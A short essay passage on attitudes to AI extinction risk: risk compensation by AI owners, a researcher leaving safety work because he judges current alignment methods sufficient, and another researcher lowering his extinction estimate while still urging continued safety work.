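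A reader of Barak's essay argued that the owners' attitude could even cancel out their safety researchers' work. If researchers make AI safer, the reader said, owners will speed up until the risk is back at the level they are willing to take. This is probably too pessimistic, since owners may not speed up enough to cancel the whole improvement. But if it is even partly true, how much risk owners will tolerate matters a great deal. An owner who became resigned to disaster, and so accepted a 5% risk of killing everyone instead of 1%, would add 320 million expected deaths.

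Optimism can also lead AI safety researchers to stop working on the problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso concluded that current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. He left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, which was a sensible choice if he is right about current methods.

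David Dalrymple, a program director at the British government's research agency ARIA, also became more optimistic. He lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Anyone who had believed the first figure could reasonably feel relieved, but even a 5% chance of extinction is plenty of reason to keep working on safety.
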